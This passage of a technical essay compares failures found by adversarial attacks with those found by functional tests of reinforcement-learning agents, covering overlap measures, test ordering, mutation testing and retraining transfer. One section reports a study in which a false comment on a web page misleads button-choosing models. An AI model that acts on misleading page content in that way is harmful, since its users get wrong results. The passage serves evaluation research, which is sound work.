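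A failure rate therefore can't establish that one test makes another unnecessary. Weng and colleagues propose calling one test more aggressive than another only if its safe set lies entirely within the other's. The cut-in is more aggressive than simple braking by this definition, but neither the cut-in nor the neural network is more aggressive than the other.

A similar reversal occurred with a simulated two-legged robot, Cassie, whose controller was trained by reinforcement learning. While slowing down at 0.2 m/s, the robot stayed up under repeated sideways pushes of 20 N but fell under pushes of 10 N. A tester who applied only the maximum force would miss these falls. Testing with false readings of only one size could miss failures in the same way, so an attack should search all sizes up to its limit.

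### A theorem about the order of testing

Weng and colleagues also proved that, averaged over all possible systems, no order of testing is more efficient than any other. The theorem covers methods that draw on the same starting states and test actions but try them in a different order or with different probabilities. For any sequence g of m test results,

Σ P(g | f, m, method 1) = Σ P(g | f, m, method 2),

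where the sums run over every possible system f. Here a system means the agent together with its surroundings.

For example, suppose there are three starting conditions and an agent either passes or fails each one, which gives eight possible agents. Whatever order the tester chooses, the first test reveals a failure in four of them, the second in two more and the third in one more. The remaining agent never fails. Using earlier results to choose the next test doesn't help, because half of the agents that are still possible fail under whichever condition is tested next.

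The theorem assumes that every system is equally likely. Under that assumption, a car 50 m behind another is equally likely to be at any distance one time step later. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that this is false for their cars, because engines limit acceleration, steering limits sideways movement and a stopped car normally stays stopped. They also argue that the successes of guided searches don't contradict the theorem, since each involved a particular system.

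The conclusion does not hold once the systems have some structure. Suppose there are four starts in a row and the agent always fails from exactly two neighbouring ones, with all three possible pairs equally likely. Testing from left to right takes an average of two tests to find a failure. Testing the second start, and then the third if the agent passes, takes an average of 1.33 tests.

Trained agents have such structure, which is why Uesato and colleagues could find failures quickly by learning from earlier versions of the same agent. If all systems were equally likely, the failures of an earlier version would provide no information about the final one. The theorem is correct, but it gives no reason to prefer random testing for a real agent.

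A search that works well on one agent may do badly on another because agents can have different weaknesses. Cassie's reinforcement learning controller was especially vulnerable to pushes from the rear left, while a controller trained by an evolutionary method was weak in a different direction. A search that started with pushes from the rear left would take longer to find failures in the second controller.

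### Two false comments on the same web page

*Too Fast to Doubt?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) is a paired comparison that shows how much difference the correction for chance can make. It tested models that choose a button on a web page without writing out any reasoning, including Jev 1.13, which was trained with reinforcement learning. Each task is a single decision, so errors cannot build up as they do in a closed loop.

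In a typical task, the page states that A is 2 and B is 3, and the user wants the agent to click True if A is greater than B and False otherwise. An attacker can change only a comment on the page. One version gives a false conclusion, that A > B is true. The other gives false evidence, that A really means −2 and B means −3.

Jev 1.13 solved 1,365 of 1,440 tasks when the comment was harmless, and the paired comparison counts only those tasks. Among them, the false conclusion caused 838 failures and the false evidence caused 867. Jev solved 183 tasks in both cases, so it failed 1,182 in at least one case and 523 in both. Dividing 523 by 1,182 gives an IoU of 44%.

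This overlap is about what chance would produce, even though an IoU of 44% looks like substantial agreement. Two unrelated sets of these sizes would share about 532 tasks. The lift is 0.98, so knowing that one comment caused a failure on a task barely helps predict whether the other would. The IoU of 1.5% in the earlier example is also what chance would produce. It is lower because each method there found only 3% of the failing starts, while each comment here caused failures in over 60% of the tasks.

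A lift close to 1 can also hide opposing patterns. The false conclusion caused confident errors, in which the model gave the wrong button a probability of at least 80%, in 26% of the easiest tasks and 65% of the hardest. For the false evidence, the rate fell from 66% of the easiest tasks to 11% of the hardest. If the two kinds of confident error were unrelated within each level of difficulty, these opposite trends would by themselves lower the overall lift to about 0.92. Differences between types of calculation would instead raise it to about 1.07, because subtraction tasks were vulnerable to both comments and percentage tasks less so. Overlap is therefore more informative when the tester calculates it separately for tasks of similar type and difficulty.

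The harmless pages are functional tests, so the study also gives some indirect evidence about how attack failures relate to ordinary ones. All four models made more mistakes on the hardest tasks than on the easiest. The false conclusion also worked better on hard tasks, where a model that can't work out the answer may accept the one in the comment. Most of its failures were therefore on tasks where functional tests also find many. The false evidence worked better on easy tasks, where the model calculates correctly from the wrong numbers, so most of its failures were on tasks where functional tests find few.

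Li and colleagues had good reason to exclude the 75 tasks that Jev 1.13 failed even with a harmless comment, since the attack did not cause those failures. The study measures the overlap between two attacks, but measuring the overlap between attacks and functional tests would require the excluded tasks.

### Failures that have no inputs in common

Comparing attacks with functional tests is harder because the two kinds of failure consist of different inputs. For the lander, a functional failure is a starting push, which is two numbers. An attack failure is a starting push plus eight false readings at every step, which adds 3,200 numbers in a 400-step episode. If an attack failure counts only when the control run from the same start succeeds without the attack, no start can belong to both sets in a deterministic simulator, so the IoU by start is zero whatever the faults are.

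A tester could still use starting conditions more loosely, by checking whether the agent fails more often with true readings from starts *near* those where an attack succeeds than from starts near those where it doesn't. The ratio of the two failure rates would work much like lift. A high ratio could mean a shared fault, but it could also mean that both tests find failures wherever the task is hard, so the tester has to compare starts of similar difficulty.

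Another option is to group failures by the true path the agent followed. Both kinds of test produce such a path, since the lander still moves through space when its altimeter is wrong. It is better to compare paths at the agent's decisive mistake than in their final moments, when most crashes look alike. To find that mistake, a tester can restart each failed run from successive moments and let a more competent agent take over with true readings. The decisive mistake comes just after the last moment from which the more competent agent can still land safely.

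Similar paths can have different causes, though, so it also helps to know which inputs the agent relied on. Kang and colleagues made heat maps of how much each input contributed to the walking robot's decisions, and the maps looked similar for two falls in the same group. For the lander that relies too heavily on altitude, the maps should look similar for a crash under attack and a crash with little fuel. The tester could then check whether the crashes share that cause by correcting the reliance on altitude and repeating both tests.

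### Injected faults

A tester can put known faults into agents and see which methods detect them, which avoids guessing at causes. This is called *mutation testing*, and each faulty agent is a *mutant*. In *µPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) based their mutants on mistakes that developers had described on GitHub and the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. They derived 15 ways to introduce such mistakes and built eight into their tool. Examples include training for too few episodes and giving too little weight to future rewards.

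Ten pairs of agents were trained for each fault. The two agents in a pair used the same random seed, but only one had the fault. A test method detects the fault in a pair if the faulty agent fails more often than the other and Fisher's exact test, a statistical test for small counts, gives a p-value below 0.05. With 100 test runs for each agent, 10 failures against 2 would count as a detection, but 9 against 2 would not.

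The researchers left out mutants that failed more than 90% of the training starts that the original passed, because almost any test would detect them. They also left out faults that did not show up even on the training starts. They then compared easy tests, on which the original agent had performed most comfortably, with hard ones chosen by a failure predictor like that of Uesato and colleagues. The table gives the average share of pairs in which each set detected the fault.

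| Environment and training method | Easy tests | Hard tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole, DQN | 66% | 71% |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 8% | 73% |
| Parking, SAC | 20% | 95% |
| Humanoid, SAC | 0% | 17% |

Thomas and colleagues summarize each comparison by dividing the difference between the two scores by the higher score. The humanoid gets the maximum value, 1.0, even though the hard tests missed the fault in 83% of pairs. The comparison also favours the hard tests because there were 100 of them and only 50 easy ones, and a given difference in failure rate is easier to detect with more runs.

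All these tests varied only the starting conditions. To include attacks, a tester could run the same attack on both agents in each pair and check whether the mutant fails significantly more often. Suppose attacks detected 7 of 10 injected faults and functional tests detected 6, including 5 that the attacks also detected. The IoU by fault would be 5/8, or 63%, even though the two methods have no inputs in common.

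This result would apply only to the kinds of fault the tester injected. Mistakes in training settings may make an agent worse at everything, in which case both methods would detect them and the overlap would be high. A specific blind spot, such as KataGo's trouble with rings of stones, is a different kind of fault. A tester could inject a blind spot by, for example, leaving all low-fuel landings out of the lander's training.

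### Repairing one set of failures and repeating the other test

Repair provides a common measure without requiring the tester to match individual failures. The tester retrains the agent on the failures from one method and then runs the other method again. Let F₀ be the functional failure rate after further training on ordinary data, and F₁ the rate after the same amount of training on attack failures. The transfer from attacks to functional tests is

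T = 1 − F₁/F₀.

If ordinary training leaves a failure rate of 1.8% and training on attack failures leaves 1.2%, the transfer is one third. Detecting this difference reliably would take roughly 6,400 functional test runs of each agent. The comparison with ordinary training is essential because extra practice alone could reduce failures.

Unlike IoU, transfer can differ between the two directions. When Kang and colleagues retrained a walking robot on MDPFuzz's crashes, QDFuzz found fewer crashes, but when they retrained it on QDFuzz's crashes, MDPFuzz found more. Transfer is also weak evidence about shared faults when the repair fails. Retraining on CureFuzz's crashes did not reduce the number that CureFuzz itself found, but it changed the agent enough that QDFuzz found 58% fewer and random testing found 48% more.

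Repairs of this kind provide some of the best evidence about attacks and functional tests, but the results are mixed. Training against an attacker helped a humanoid robot on real terrain, while training against pixel attacks did not help the Jumper agent on new levels. Neither experiment shows which individual failures disappeared.

### What a direct comparison would need

None of the studies here reports the overlap between observation-attack failures and functional failures for a single agent, though one may exist elsewhere. Several came close. Oikarinen and colleagues tested the same Procgen agents on new levels and under attack, and Fan and colleagues ran the same driving agents with true and false readings, but both report average results. Comparisons between attack suites and incident records match them by broad category, such as whether anyone attacked the agent, rather than by individual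 fault.

A direct study could use a simulated lander or walking robot, because both have few readings and run quickly. It would need several independently trained agents, since one agent's faults may be unusual, and the same oracle for both kinds of test. The main steps would be:

1. Draw a large set of starting conditions from a realistic distribution and run each agent with true readings. Use a planner or a better agent to remove starts that are impossible.
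2. From every start that the agent passes, search for false readings that make it fail, within limits based on measured sensor errors. Repeat with random errors of the same size.
3. Give a search for failing starts the same amount of computing time as the attack, with all readings true.
4. Run each search at least twice with different random seeds, to measure how much each method overlaps with itself.
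5. Pool the failures, hide which method produced each one, and group them by the agent's decisive mistake.
6. Retrain one copy of the agent on the attack failures, one on the functional failures and one on ordinary data. Test all three on new starts and against newly trained attackers.

The attackers in the last step have to be new because an agent can learn to resist one attacker and remain vulnerable to another, as KataGo did. The starts should also be new because an agent may learn only the ones in its retraining data.

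The results should include the size of both sets, the number of shared groups, the share of each set that also appears in the other, and the lift, stating which cases it includes. Readers can then calculate any other measure. Injecting a few known faults beforehand would show whether the grouping works. If two methods detect the same injected fault but their failures are placed in different groups, the groups are too fine.

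Adding failures from actual use would show which of the shared groups matter in operation. For a robot, these failures could come from logs of its sensor readings, its actions and an independent measurement of its true position. The tester could then assign each real failure to a group and count how many belong to groups that only attacks had found.
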